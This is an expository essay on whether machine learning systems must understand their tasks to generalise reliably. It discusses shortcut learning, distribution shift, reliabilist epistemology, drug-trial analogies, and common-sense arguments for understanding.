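# Whether machine learning systems must understand in order to generalise reliably

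## What reliability, generalisation and understanding mean

A machine learning system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. To build one that recognises pneumonia or stop signs, developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers until the outputs match the answers in a large collection of solved cases. The result often works well, but usually nobody can state the rule it follows, so people rely on such systems mainly because of their track record of successes and failures in tests and in use. A system generalises when its success carries over to cases outside the training collection. Engineers, statisticians and philosophers disagree about what justifies expecting that. Some hold that a good enough track record is sufficient, while others hold that a system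 must understand, in some sense, what it is doing to behave dependably in new conditions.

An invented example illustrates most of the disagreement. Two hospitals, North and South, pool their chest X-rays so that developers can build a program that flags pneumonia. North takes in nearly all of the region's pneumonia patients and few others, and its scanner leaves a small bright mark in the corner of every image. Half of the pooled images show pneumonia. Two teams each produce a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into classes. Each classifier gets 100 of the 10,000 test images (1%) wrong, split evenly between missed cases and false alarms, so the test results don't distinguish the two. Classifier A responds to cloudy patches in the lung tissue, while classifier B responds to the mark, which matches the diagnosis in 99% of images. When North buys a scanner that leaves no mark, A works as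 before, but B labels every patient healthy.

B relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the available data but is not what the task is about. B is realistic. Chest X-ray collections contain traces of the equipment and processing that produced them, and *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that models may readily learn these "fingerprints". In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe a hypothetical prostate cancer model with a similar problem. It is trained on images from a high-resolution research scanner, mostly of younger men, and then used on patients of different ages scanned on ordinary machines. The model may end up using image quality to predict cancer risk.

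### Training, held-out tests and the single population

A figure like 1% is based on statistical learning theory, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan set out for philosophers in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The theory assumes that N pairs (X, Y), here images and their correct diagnoses, are drawn at random from a probability distribution P, which determines how often each combination occurs. Training searches for a function f that maps images to diagnoses. The accuracy of f is the probability that f(X) = Y for a new pair from P.

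Developers need data both to pick f and to estimate its accuracy, and using the same images for both overstates its accuracy. A flexible enough function can fit its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Grote and colleagues point out that a deep neural network (the many-layered kind of function behind most current systems) trained on pure noise will fit that noise closely and then fail on the next sample. So developers hold some of the data back as a test set. They may use it only once, because using the test images to choose between candidates is in effect training on them.

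With that discipline, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how far the test result is likely to be from the true accuracy. On N random cases, the probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). For 10,000 images and a gap of two percentage points, this is 2e^(−8), less than one in a thousand. That probability applies before anyone draws the sample, and an unlucky sample can still mislead. The bound is the same for A and B because it doesn't depend on the inner workings of f.

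The theory does assume that later cases come from the same distribution P as the test images. Cases that do are in-distribution, cases from a different population are out-of-distribution, and the theory offers no guarantee for the second kind. This distinction is clear for an X-ray classifier but hard to draw for the largest current models. Grote and colleagues ask whether developers can still find unseen test data for a model trained on more or less the whole internet, and whether "outside the training distribution" still has a clear meaning for such a model.

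### How the population can change

A distribution shift is a change between the cases in training and testing and the cases a system later meets. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by writing the distribution in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

P(Y|X) is the chance of a diagnosis given the image, and P(X|Y) is the chance of an image given the diagnosis. Each main kind of shift changes one factor but not the factor it is multiplied by.

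In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. North's new scanner is another example. If the lung tissue determines the diagnosis, a cloudy lung means pneumonia with or without a mark in the corner, so the relation between the full image and the diagnosis is unchanged. But B uses only the mark. Among unmarked images, the share with pneumonia was 1% under the old scanner and is 50% under the new one, so the relation B relies on no longer holds. How much harm a shift does depends on which features a system uses, and the scores of A and B don't show this.

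In label shift, or prevalence shift, the frequency of the answers, P(Y), changes while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Suppose the hospitals start screening the general public, and only 1% of the people screened have pneumonia. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are sick and 9,900 are healthy. Either classifier correctly flags 99 of the sick people and wrongly flags 99 of the healthy ones. The error rate is still 1%, but for both A and B, half of the alarms are now false, compared with one in a hundred before.

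Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while the images stay the same. Doctors might revise the definition of pneumonia so that faint patches count, or a new hospital might grade by a different policy. Grote and colleagues mention that many early symptoms of COVID-19 lost their predictive value after the virus mutated. Responding to lung tissue does not protect A from concept drift, because training fixed how A diagnoses from that tissue. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for changes in labelling unless someone knows how the labels changed, and they expect hospitals may have to relabel some of the data.

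In practice, different kinds of shift tend to occur together. When a model trained on adult X-rays is used on children, both the appearance of the images and the rates of disease change. *From Adults to Children* (2026) examines this situation. The mixture matters because each kind of shift needs a different repair. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note that recalibrating a model for a new disease rate can make it much worse if the real cause was a new scanner. They also tested ways to detect shifts, using sets of 250 mammography exams with an altered mix of scanners. A check that compared only the model's outputs with earlier ones caught 25% of the shifts, while most checks on the images themselves caught at least 80%.

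### Ordinary, rare, shifted and hostile cases

"A new case" can therefore mean several things, and people who argue about generalisation do not always mean the same one. The next patient examined on the same scanners is an ordinary new case, and the 1% figure applies to her directly.

Rare cases also belong to the tested population, but the test hardly measures performance on them. If one patient in 5,000 has a malformed lung, a test on 10,000 images contains about two such patients. System A could fail on every malformed lung and still have an error rate of 1%.

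Shifted cases lie outside the population, so the figure does not apply to them without a further reason to extend it. An opponent looks for an input on which the system fails instead of drawing cases at random. To fool B, he only has to paste a bright mark onto a healthy patient's image. A is vulnerable too. Grote and colleagues describe attacks that change an image in ways no human can perceive and still produce grave errors. A can have an excellent average and still fail against an opponent who submits the one image in a million that fools it.

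This is why "reliable" is incomplete on its own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, require a claim of reliability to include a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence, and they no longer accept the evidence once the conditions or the system materially change. By that standard, the claim that B is reliable is sound only for North's old scanner. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats error rate as only one part of reliability, along with whether a system behaves the same way on repeated runs, degrades gracefully, can recognise when it is likely to fail, and keeps the harm from its failures bounded. A modest system can do better on these criteria, within its limits, than a very capable one.

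A definition of failure can settle the dispute in advance. For systems that generate text, Pan and colleagues count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. Extended to X-rays, that rule would count B as failing on every image, including the 99% it gets right, and the claim that reliability needs sound inner workings would become true by definition. Reliability here therefore means how often a system performs correctly under stated conditions, regardless of the process it uses.

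### Three senses of understanding

"Understanding" is less well defined. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that disputes over whether AI systems understand often come more from different criteria for understanding than from different evidence. The word is used in at least three senses.

One sense of "understanding" is conscious or meaningful comprehension, as when a person who speaks Chinese knows what a sentence means. The American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) made this sense famous in a 1980 article. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts, he imagined himself alone in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters that people slip under the door. His replies persuade those outside that a Chinese speaker is in the room, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer, which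 also applies rules to symbols, has no grasp of their meaning. Whether or not he was right, this sense can be set aside in a dispute about reliability, because the thought experiment assumes that the replies are good, so the missing comprehension causes no errors.

In a different sense, understanding is the ability to explain something and to say what would happen if it were otherwise. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces one version of this to the philosopher James Woodward, for whom understanding an outcome means grasping the factors on which it depends and what would follow from changing them. It takes another from Alison Hills, who describes understanding as cognitive control, a cluster of abilities that show mastery of the link between a fact and the reasons for it. Because these are abilities, an examiner can test for them, for example by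 asking what this image would look like if the patient had taken antibiotics for a week, or whether the diagnosis would change if she lay in South's scanner.

An internal causal model could produce such answers. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Lagnado describes an emerging view that people build these models and run them to compare what happened with what might have happened. A causal model represents what causes what, as well as which things occur together. In an example from Castro and colleagues, sunlight damages skin cells and also raises vitamin D. Vitamin D levels therefore predict skin damage, but on this model taking supplements would not affect the damaged cells. A system with only the correlation could predict skin damage well but would give the wrong advice about supplements. Likewise, the mark in the corner predicts pneumonia but does not cause it.

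The dispute is mostly about understanding in this last sense, a grasp of how things depend on one another that lets a system work out what would happen if conditions changed. The what-if questions are the outward test of this grasp. The example doesn't establish that A has it and B lacks it. A responds to the right feature, but it may contain nothing about how an infection clouds a lung, and it may be unable to answer the question about antibiotics. So if A stays accurate on the new scanner, the reason could be understanding or merely a well-chosen correlation, and the two sides will describe its success differently.

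### Grasping the system, and trusting it

A system's understanding of its task is also separate from anybody's understanding of the system. If B were replaced with a single line of code, "if there is a mark, report pneumonia", its developers would understand it completely, but it would have no grasp of disease. An experienced radiologist understands lungs, but nobody can inspect her brain to check. Both kinds of understanding are involved when a developer inspects a classifier to find out which features it uses. Anyone who inspected B would stop using it off-site because they understood it better, even though B itself had not changed.

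Trust also needs to be distinguished from reliance. People rely on a thermometer and are annoyed if it fails. They trust a doctor, from whom they expect honesty and some concern for their interests as well as accuracy, and they feel betrayed if she misleads them. Much of the literature uses "trust" to mean only reliance. In computational reliabilism, for instance, trust in a system is justified when the system has a suitable history of correct outputs. Eamon Duede, whose argument Grote and colleagues report, thinks that depending on a machine learning model is unlike depending on either a scientific instrument or a human expert. People can check the theory-based procedure behind an instrument and have ways of assessing an expert, but he thinks the opacity of machine learning models prevents both kinds of check. Emily Sullivan disagrees and holds that people can assess these models much as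 they assess simulations.

Pan and colleagues firmly favour reliance for AI agents, which are systems that act by calling tools and changing files. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, restrict its authority as they would an untrusted network account's, and not treat it as a moral subject.

### Three questions that run together

Writers conflate three questions whose answers can differ: whether understanding is necessary for a system to be reliable, whether it is necessary for good evidence that the system is reliable, and whether it is enough for trust.

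B stays at 99% as long as the old scanner and the mix of patients stay the same, so reliability under fixed conditions does not require understanding. The open question is whether reliability requires it when conditions vary. A system might cope with every scanner in the country through a vast stock of separate habits, and a hospital might still have no way of finding this out beforehand. Queloz and Beckmann describe a doctor in that position, who has an unusual case, a proposed diagnosis, and a model whose 95% benchmark score is compatible with heavy use of shortcuts. She could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the causes of the disease, which are what she is asking the model about. They conclude that she needs to know about the process inside the model. Their argument is about her evidence, and it does not show that a model without understanding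 would misdiagnose her patient.

A radiologist who understands chest disease perfectly may still be untrustworthy if her hospital pays her for every admission, because she then has a reason to give false diagnoses. She can answer any what-if question about the image, and her understanding makes her false diagnoses harder to catch.

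## The case that a tested record is enough

In 1979 the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. This theory, process reliabilism, doesn't require the believer to know how the process works or be able to prove that it is reliable. Most people can't describe what their eyes and brain do with light, but they are still justified in believing that a door is shut when they see it shut, because vision in ordinary conditions usually gets such things right. Goldman required a real tendency, not a run of luck, and illustrated the difference with an espresso machine. A bad machine can make one good cup by accident, but if today's good cup came from a reliable machine, tomorrow's is more likely to be good too.

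Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, apply reliabilism to machine learning using a standard example of two birdwatchers. A novice and an expert both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice guessed, so only the expert's belief is justified, even though she can't describe the mental steps behind it. A classifier that has processed millions of bird photographs is in the expert's position. It is very accurate on birds like those in its training set, and on a reliabilist view that is enough to justify believing its output. Smart and colleagues think most people who use opaque models are already reliabilists, though they don't know the term.

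The theory suits computers because of a problem that the philosopher Paul Humphreys described in the 2000s. Nobody can check a computation of many billions of steps line by line, as a mathematician can check a proof. Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of the process that matter for justifying its result. It is essentially opaque if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, distinguish two reasons a person might be unable to justify the steps. She may have no access to them because the machine discards them too quickly, or she may have all of them but not enough time to check them. An engineer who knows the hardware could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but this is impossible for most scientific computing. If justification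 required checking the steps, scientists would not be justified in believing their own simulations. Durán and Formanek drop the requirement and look for evidence outside the computation.

### What computational reliabilists accept as evidence

According to computational reliabilism, a history of correct outputs is only part of the evidence required. Verification and validation is one of the position's four sources of reliability. Verification means checking that a program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation means comparing its results with measurements of the real system.

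Another method is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures and see where their results agree. Durán and Formanek give the example of two epidemic simulations for Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, while the other represented regional populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the share of the population affected was 5% to 10% larger in the regional model, which assumed more uniform mixing. This gives researchers reason to trust the predicted timing but to be cautious about the predicted size.

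The remaining sources are the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations and the knowledge of experts. Programmers choosing a layout for a simulated network can draw on layouts that worked in earlier projects. Experts select a model's assumptions and judge what range its results should fall in. Durán and Formanek consider expertise weak evidence in most cases, because it can be idiosyncratic, but they give it more weight in climate science, where validation data are scarce.

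Durán and Formanek also depart from Goldman on one point. His theory does not require anyone to justify the process itself, but they require a researcher who relies on a verification method to give reasons for thinking it reliable. Those reasons will usually appeal to further methods, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends. This is a real gap, but hardly peculiar to computers, since a laboratory that calibrates one thermometer against another faces it too.

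Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first, technical performance, covers accuracy and how developers collected the data, handled errors and tested the system on out-of-distribution cases. His cautionary example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients overdoses after inadequate testing missed critical software bugs. The second, scientific practice, concerns how well a system incorporates established concepts and theories. BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible COVID-19 treatment in 2020, does well here because it works from a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs. The third type is social and consists of debate, replication and further testing by other people. Other researchers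 objected that baricitinib could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for immunodeficient patients, and the debate led BenevolentAI's users to accept that its recommendation held only for some patients.

A system that Durán rejects shows most clearly how much these extra demands matter. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Durán puts its accuracy at about 95%. To check that it had not merely memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%, close to chance. This is a good record by the usual technical standards. Durán still calls the system unreliable, because nothing in it connects facial features with anything that psychologists, sociologists or lawyers know about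 crime. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", and by reliability he means a propensity to be right over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that have not come up yet.

The face classifier may well be reliable for photographs drawn from the same sources. Durán's complaint is better read as saying that a score of 95% on those photographs is a poor reason to believe what the network reports about anyone else. But if established theory counts as evidence of reliability, his side's case does depend on understanding, though it is the scientists' understanding and not the system's. A large network that learns from raw data may have few scientific concepts built into it. Durán allows that the outputs of such a system can still be justified if the relevant experts test them afterwards, as they would test a proposed drug in clinical trials. The most defensible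 version of the position is therefore that the system itself need not understand anything, as long as people who understand the subject have tested it properly.

### Drugs, trials and competence

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieves pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London based an argument about AI on such gaps in medical knowledge, which he describes as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Ratti and Zuchowski reconstruct his argument in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*. Researchers often establish that a drug is associated with recovery without a theory that predicts it and without knowing what the molecule does in the body. They rely instead on randomised controlled trials, which assign patients to a treatment or a comparison group by chance, so that a large difference in outcomes is probably due to the treatment, whatever the mechanism.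 Machine learning in medicine has the same three features, and London proposes to judge it by similar methods. Anyone who insists on knowing the mechanism before relying on a system would, to be consistent, also have to reject many drugs.

Some researchers have already run such trials. Ratti and Zuchowski cite a 2023 Swedish study by Lång and colleagues, which randomly assigned 80,033 women in a breast-screening programme to either two human readers or one human reader with an AI system. Early results showed similar cancer detection in both groups and a much lower workload for staff in the AI group. This is better evidence than a test score because the system was used with real patients and staff, but it is evidence about a human and a machine working together in one screening programme.

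Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the comparison with drugs offers a research strategy, though it does not prove that trials will work equally well for AI. Being opaque or atheoretic does not imply that a trial will succeed, and trials in medicine succeed in spite of these features. Ratti and Zuchowski take the content of the strategy from earlier work by London and Jonathan Kimmelman on clinical translation, the process that turns a promising molecule into a usable treatment. This process produces both a pill and information about the dose, the timing, which patients the drug helps or harms, and what outcome to expect. A doctor uses the information to judge whether her patient resembles those for whom the drug worked.

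They propose a similar package for machine learning, called a "learning ensemble". It would record the circumstances in which the system was built and in which it works, including its users, its hardware and the source of its data. It would also give the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and the intended uses, with evidence that the system can serve them. In the example of the two hospitals, the record would name North's scanner. When North bought a new one, the staff would know that their evidence about classifier B no longer applied, even if they never discovered the mark in the corner. This is probably the strongest argument for the approach, since careful records would spare the staff from having to look inside the classifier. But it works only if somebody thought to list the scanner. The record also has to cover changes to the model itself, because aspirin stays the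 same after its trial, while developers may go on retraining a model, and each retraining produces a system that the trial did not test.

The best-known phrase on this side of the debate is "competence without comprehension", from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024). He credited the idea to Charles Darwin and Alan Turing. Natural selection produces animals that do clever things for reasons they don't grasp, and Turing showed how a machine could do arithmetic by following simple rules without knowing what a number is. Dennett thought comprehension is built up from many smaller competences, so requiring a system to understand before crediting it with an ability gets the order wrong. This is a good reply to people who infer that a system's success must be fake because it lacks understanding. It doesn't settle how well a particular competence will carry over to new conditions,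 since natural selection shaped an animal's abilities under the conditions its ancestors lived in.

Smart and colleagues accept that a reliable model can justify a belief, but deny that it can justify every decision based on that belief. A prisoner whose sentence depends on a computer-generated risk score can't argue with the score or tell the model about extenuating circumstances. Smart and colleagues therefore want human procedures around the model that let the prisoner contest the result and hold somebody accountable for it. Their argument limits what people may do with a reliable system, but doesn't weaken the evidence that the system is reliable.

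### Whether past accuracy can justify reliance

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that past accuracy alone justifies them. The record of deep learning in general is no help, because nobody has counted the failed models that researchers discarded, and those failures would not count against a good model anyway. The record of a particular model is more relevant but still not enough. Training can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave differently in use. Unusual events are also much more common in many real populations than a bell curve would suggest, so even a large test set misses many of them. Scientists could work out where a transparent model would fail by examining what it relies on, but deep learning models are too opaque for this.

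Duede asks whether scientists' reasons for relying on other things they can't fully follow also apply to deep networks. He starts with physical instruments such as the Geiger counter, in which a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas, which frees more electrons until there is a measurable charge. Because the radiation causes the reading, a user can rely on the instrument without understanding how it works. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know why their lenses magnified, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH. Once they had established the conditions under which the instrument worked, the physical process made it reliable. A computer simulation is different, because its reliability depends on principles that people selected and can defend. Duede argues that neither reason applies to a deep network, because its output comes from a learned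 mathematical function with no direct causal link to the thing it describes, and nobody knows what principles the function embodies.

For a related reason, Duede argues, relying on a network can't be justified the way relying on an expert can. A physicist can accept a theorem without reading the proof because a respected mathematician vouches for it and other mathematicians have reviewed it, but somebody must have been able to check the proof. Nobody can evaluate a network's reasons for its outputs, even if it has them. Software that highlights the influential parts of an input doesn't reveal those reasons, because it only estimates how the output would change if the input changed, and people have to guess the reasons from that. Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning needs a new kind of justification and expects experimental study of the networks to provide some of it.

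A computational reliabilist can fairly answer that she never proposed to rely on accuracy alone. She can also ask Duede why careful testing was enough for telescopes whose optics nobody understood but isn't enough for a network. Duede answers that networks are mathematical functions and not physical processes, but it is hard to see why this should settle the question. A network with fixed weights behaves at least as consistently as mercury does. The cases people give it can change, but this is also true of the patients who take a drug.

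A better reason for treating thermometers and networks differently is that a thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 22 degrees will be close to right at 21, whereas a network can classify one image correctly and fail on another that looks identical to a human. Each test of a network is therefore evidence about fewer untested cases than a test of a thermometer. In this weaker form, Duede's objection is still a reason to demand more tests and more varied ones.

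Duede's objection is entirely about whether people can inspect the system. A network that understood lung disease perfectly would trouble him just as much if nobody could inspect it. The one-line program that could replace B would not trouble him in this way, because anyone could see when it would fail.

### Which cases to count

An error rate is always a rate over some class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes. Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in 1998. A glimpse of a bird at dusk counts as seeing, as seeing in poor light, and as seeing a small moving object in poor light. The success rate differs for each description, and Goldman's theory does not determine which rate decides whether the resulting belief is justified.

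Classifier B, which goes by North's mark alone, shows how far apart the rates can be. The 10,000 test images divide as follows.

| Class of images | Images | B's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| All images from North | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| All images from South | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Healthy patients at North | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Patients with pneumonia at South | 50 | 50 | 100% |

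A careful tester would probably break the results down by hospital first, and would find nothing. Suppose a nurse at North, who has no symptoms, has a chest X-ray for a routine medical. She is a patient at North, where B is wrong 1% of the time, and she is almost certainly one of North's healthy patients, for whom B is always wrong. Both figures are correct, and the hospital needs to know which one to use for her.

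Animals face the same difficulty. Dragonflies find water by the way it polarises light. Smart and colleagues point out that oil polarises light far more strongly, so dragonflies land in pools of oil and get stuck. Whether "land where the light is polarised" is a reliable rule depends on whether we count places with oil.

Stefan Buijsman argued in *Erkenntnis* that reliabilists need a method for fixing the range over which they measure reliability. In practice a protocol can do much of this by naming the intended population before the test and requiring separate results for subgroups. Durán accepts that reliability may turn out to be local. His example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which had some success with cancer patients in the United States in the 2010s. In South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgement of local doctors. (A mismatch with local doctors is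 not necessarily an error, so these figures are weaker evidence than a count of mistakes would be.)

A protocol still has to name the right subgroups, and there are endless possible ones. Choosing well takes some knowledge of what affects the result, which is the difficulty Queloz and Beckmann raised about the doctor looking for "similar" cases. But a human radiologist's error rate raises the same difficulty, and nobody concludes from it that radiologists don't understand lungs. The generality problem is about how to describe the evidence, whatever produced the answers. Access to the system's workings would make the problem easier to manage, since anyone who knew that B relied on the mark would immediately check the healthy patients at North.

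### Strange errors

Suppose a radiologist and a machine both misread 1% of images. The radiologist mostly misreads faint patches and blurred images, and her colleagues know when to ask for a second opinion. The machine misreads some images that a first-year student would get right. The philosophers Charles Rathkopf and Bert Heinrichs call such mistakes "strange errors". The argument is that equal error rates don't make the two equally dependable, because people can anticipate the radiologist's mistakes and guard against them.

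*In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) tries to answer a related argument about severity from Humphreys, who held that a single error can be too rare to affect the success rate and still be bad enough that people should stop regarding the system as reliable. Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket that destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software included a component from Ariane 4 that tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. The component had worked on the older rocket, whose flight path never produced a number too large to fit.

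Durán replies that users should ask what sort of failure occurred before giving up on the system. If the same grave error recurs when people rerun the program under similar conditions, it is probably systematic and not bad luck. This test is of little use for a typical image classifier, which gives the same answer to the same image every time, so nearly all its mistakes would count as systematic. Nor can anyone use the test on a rocket that has already exploded. His advice on systematic errors is more helpful. When conditions have moved outside the tested range, as when people began to wear surgical masks in front of face-recognition cameras, users should stop relying on the system until they have restored the old conditions or adapted it. When the evidence for reliability was of the wrong kind, they should replace that evidence. When nobody foresaw the problem, he relies on other people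 to catch it. For example, the drug-monitoring system NarxCare flagged a woman as a likely drug abuser because prescriptions for her pets were under her name, a mistake that a doctor who checked her history could have corrected.

A reliabilist might add that strange errors can be an advantage. Suppose two radiologists each miss 1% of pneumonia cases and tend to miss the same faint ones. A second reading then catches very few of the missed cases. If a machine also misses 1%, but its misses are independent of one radiologist's, the two together miss about one case in 10,000. This works only if that radiologist reads every image herself and does not defer to the machine. Strange errors remain a drawback for a machine working alone, and testers should record how many errors it makes, where they fall and how much harm they do.

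This objection has more to do with the system's own understanding than the earlier ones do. People take a bizarre mistake as evidence of how the system reached its correct answers. Durán mentions a well-known case in which an image classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. Once people know this, they also doubt the classifier's correct identifications of wolves. The practical worry, though, is that nobody can predict the errors, because people lack access to how the classifier works. Knowing more about it would remove much of this worry, even if the classifier understood no more than before.

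### Right, but nearly wrong

Many philosophers, including Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, have argued that knowledge requires safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, which means that in very similar situations, a person who formed the belief in the same way would still be right. In the usual example, someone holds one of a million lottery tickets and believes, based only on the odds, that she has lost. Beliefs formed this way are right 999,999 times in a million, but many philosophers deny that she knows she has lost, because a small difference in how the balls fell would have made her the winner.

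B has the same weakness. Suppose a patient with pneumonia has an X-ray at North on the old scanner's last day. B correctly reports pneumonia, and it is right on 99% of images from that scanner. If the new scanner had arrived a day earlier, B would have classified her as healthy. Classifier A would have been right on either day, so only A's diagnosis is safe, even though the two classifiers have identical records.

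Reliabilists can reply that safety is a condition on knowledge, and that their claim was only about justification. On the old scanner's last day, the staff had excellent evidence for B's report, and it would be harsh to call their belief unjustified. The reply is correct, but the staff's justification does not protect the patients who arrive the next morning.

The propensity version of reliabilism is a stronger answer. The philosopher William Alston, whom Durán follows, counts an instrument as reliable if it would usually give good results over an appropriate range of cases "if and when they occur". An image from a new scanner is one of those cases. Testers can therefore try to measure safety directly by running the classifier on images from several scanners, or by editing the corner of an image and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. B would fail the second test. But testers must choose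 which changes to try, and a system may depend on something they haven't thought to vary.

Unlike Duede's objection, this one is about the system, not anyone's view of it. Whether B would have been right a day later doesn't depend on whether its workings are public or hidden. A system that could work out how a new scanner alters an image might stay accurate through that change and many others, so understanding would be one way to make its answers safe. It isn't the only way, since A's diagnosis would still be right with the new scanner even if A had only learned a well-chosen correlation.

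## The case that dependable behaviour in new conditions needs understanding

Classifier A would still work after the change of scanner because it had learned the right correlation. Many researchers doubt that learning the right correlations is enough for a system to handle everything it will meet outside the test set, and they conclude that it also needs understanding. They give three separate arguments, each for a different kind of understanding: common sense, knowledge of causes, and the ability to master new tasks from little experience.

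### Situations nobody foresaw

An image classifier may recognise school buses well and still fail on one that is lying on its side on a snowy road. The example comes from *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He and several computer scientists draw a general argument from such cases:

1. The world keeps producing situations that no collection of examples contains, and some of them matter a great deal.
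2. Nobody can count on a system whose skill comes only from examples when it meets a situation unlike all of them.
3. People cope with such situations by using common sense, and nothing else would do the job.
4. A system that has to work dependably in the open world therefore needs common sense.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque supports the first premise with an invented example in *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017), in which somebody estimates the average of a trillion numbers by drawing some at random. Most of the numbers are tiny, but a thousand of them are around 100 trillion, which puts the true average at 100,000. The first ten draws average 100. Every thousand draws or so, a number near a million turns up, which raises the average to about 1,000, and much rarer numbers near 10 billion raise it to 10,000. It then stays there through a billion draws,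 so the estimate looks solid, but it is only a tenth of the true average. A billion draws would miss all of the thousand giant numbers about 37% of the time. Levesque then lets each number stand for the deaths a new technology might cause in a year, compared with 36,000 deaths without it. The estimate of 10,000 would make the technology look worth introducing, when the true average shows that it isn't.

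To support the second premise, Marcus describes a small neural network that learns to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even, so they all end in 0. It copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111 it typically answers 1110, because the last digit was 0 in every training example. People see from a few examples that the rule is to copy every digit.

Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to use ordinary, experiential knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals, and stress that this takes more than knowing facts. For decades, Doug Lenat's Cyc project recorded things everybody knows, such as that people who die stay dead, and by 2019 it also had more than 1,100 procedures for drawing conclusions from them. Brachman and Levesque compare systems like this to calculators, because a user has to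 choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. People mostly follow routines, such as driving to work, and fall back on common sense when something unusual happens. They quickly find a plausible explanation from past experience and choose what to do next, and they stop to analyse the problem only if that fails. A machine with common sense would therefore have to notice when its routine no longer fits. Brachman and Levesque would not deploy any autonomous system without common sense.

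Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis put more weight on knowledge. According to Trujillo's *A phenomenological reply to Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's Rebooting AI*, their notion of common sense includes a grasp of physical objects, time, space and causality. They also want "deep understanding", the ability to look at any scenario and answer a journalist's questions about who did what, where, when, why and how. Marcus makes the boldest claim of the group, that people won't be able to rely on AI systems in conditions that differ from the training data unless those systems reason over detailed internal models of the world. His main example in 2020 was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a prompt saying that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected them, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house". Later models answer questions like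 this easily, so the example is now only of historical interest.

In *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2020) borrows the phrase "barrier of meaning" from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota for the belief that humans understand the situations they meet while machines do not. She is more cautious, writing only that this lack "may" underlie the limits on AI's reliability. Participants at a 2018 workshop she helped to organise shared that intuition but could not define understanding, so they listed things that accompany it in living creatures, such as innate knowledge of objects, the use of analogies, causal models, awareness of one's own thinking, and having a body. One participant thought that anyone who believes understanding is a single process should have to show this from data on human minds.

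If the argument is right, extra training data should keep improving performance on ordinary cases while bizarre failures on unusual ones persist. A system that coped with real surprises but had no common sense would refute it. Brachman and Levesque's definition makes such a system hard to imagine, though, because common sense is by definition an ability to act effectively, and a system that coped well enough would automatically have it. Marcus's version takes more risk. He named a particular ingredient, structured internal models, and a system could turn out to be dependable without it. (Some theorists have tried to prove that this is impossible.)

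One reply is that wide enough training data makes unforeseen cases familiar. Levesque's example assumes that people draw cases at random, but developers can search for rare cases or simulate them. Overturned buses are rare on any one street, but people photograph them and write about them, so training data drawn from much of the internet probably includes many examples. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made a related argument in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus answers that Sutton's examples, such as games and speech recognition, are closed domains. He contrasts them with Apollo 13, where someone had to work out how to fix an air filter problem with what was on board before the astronauts ran out of air.

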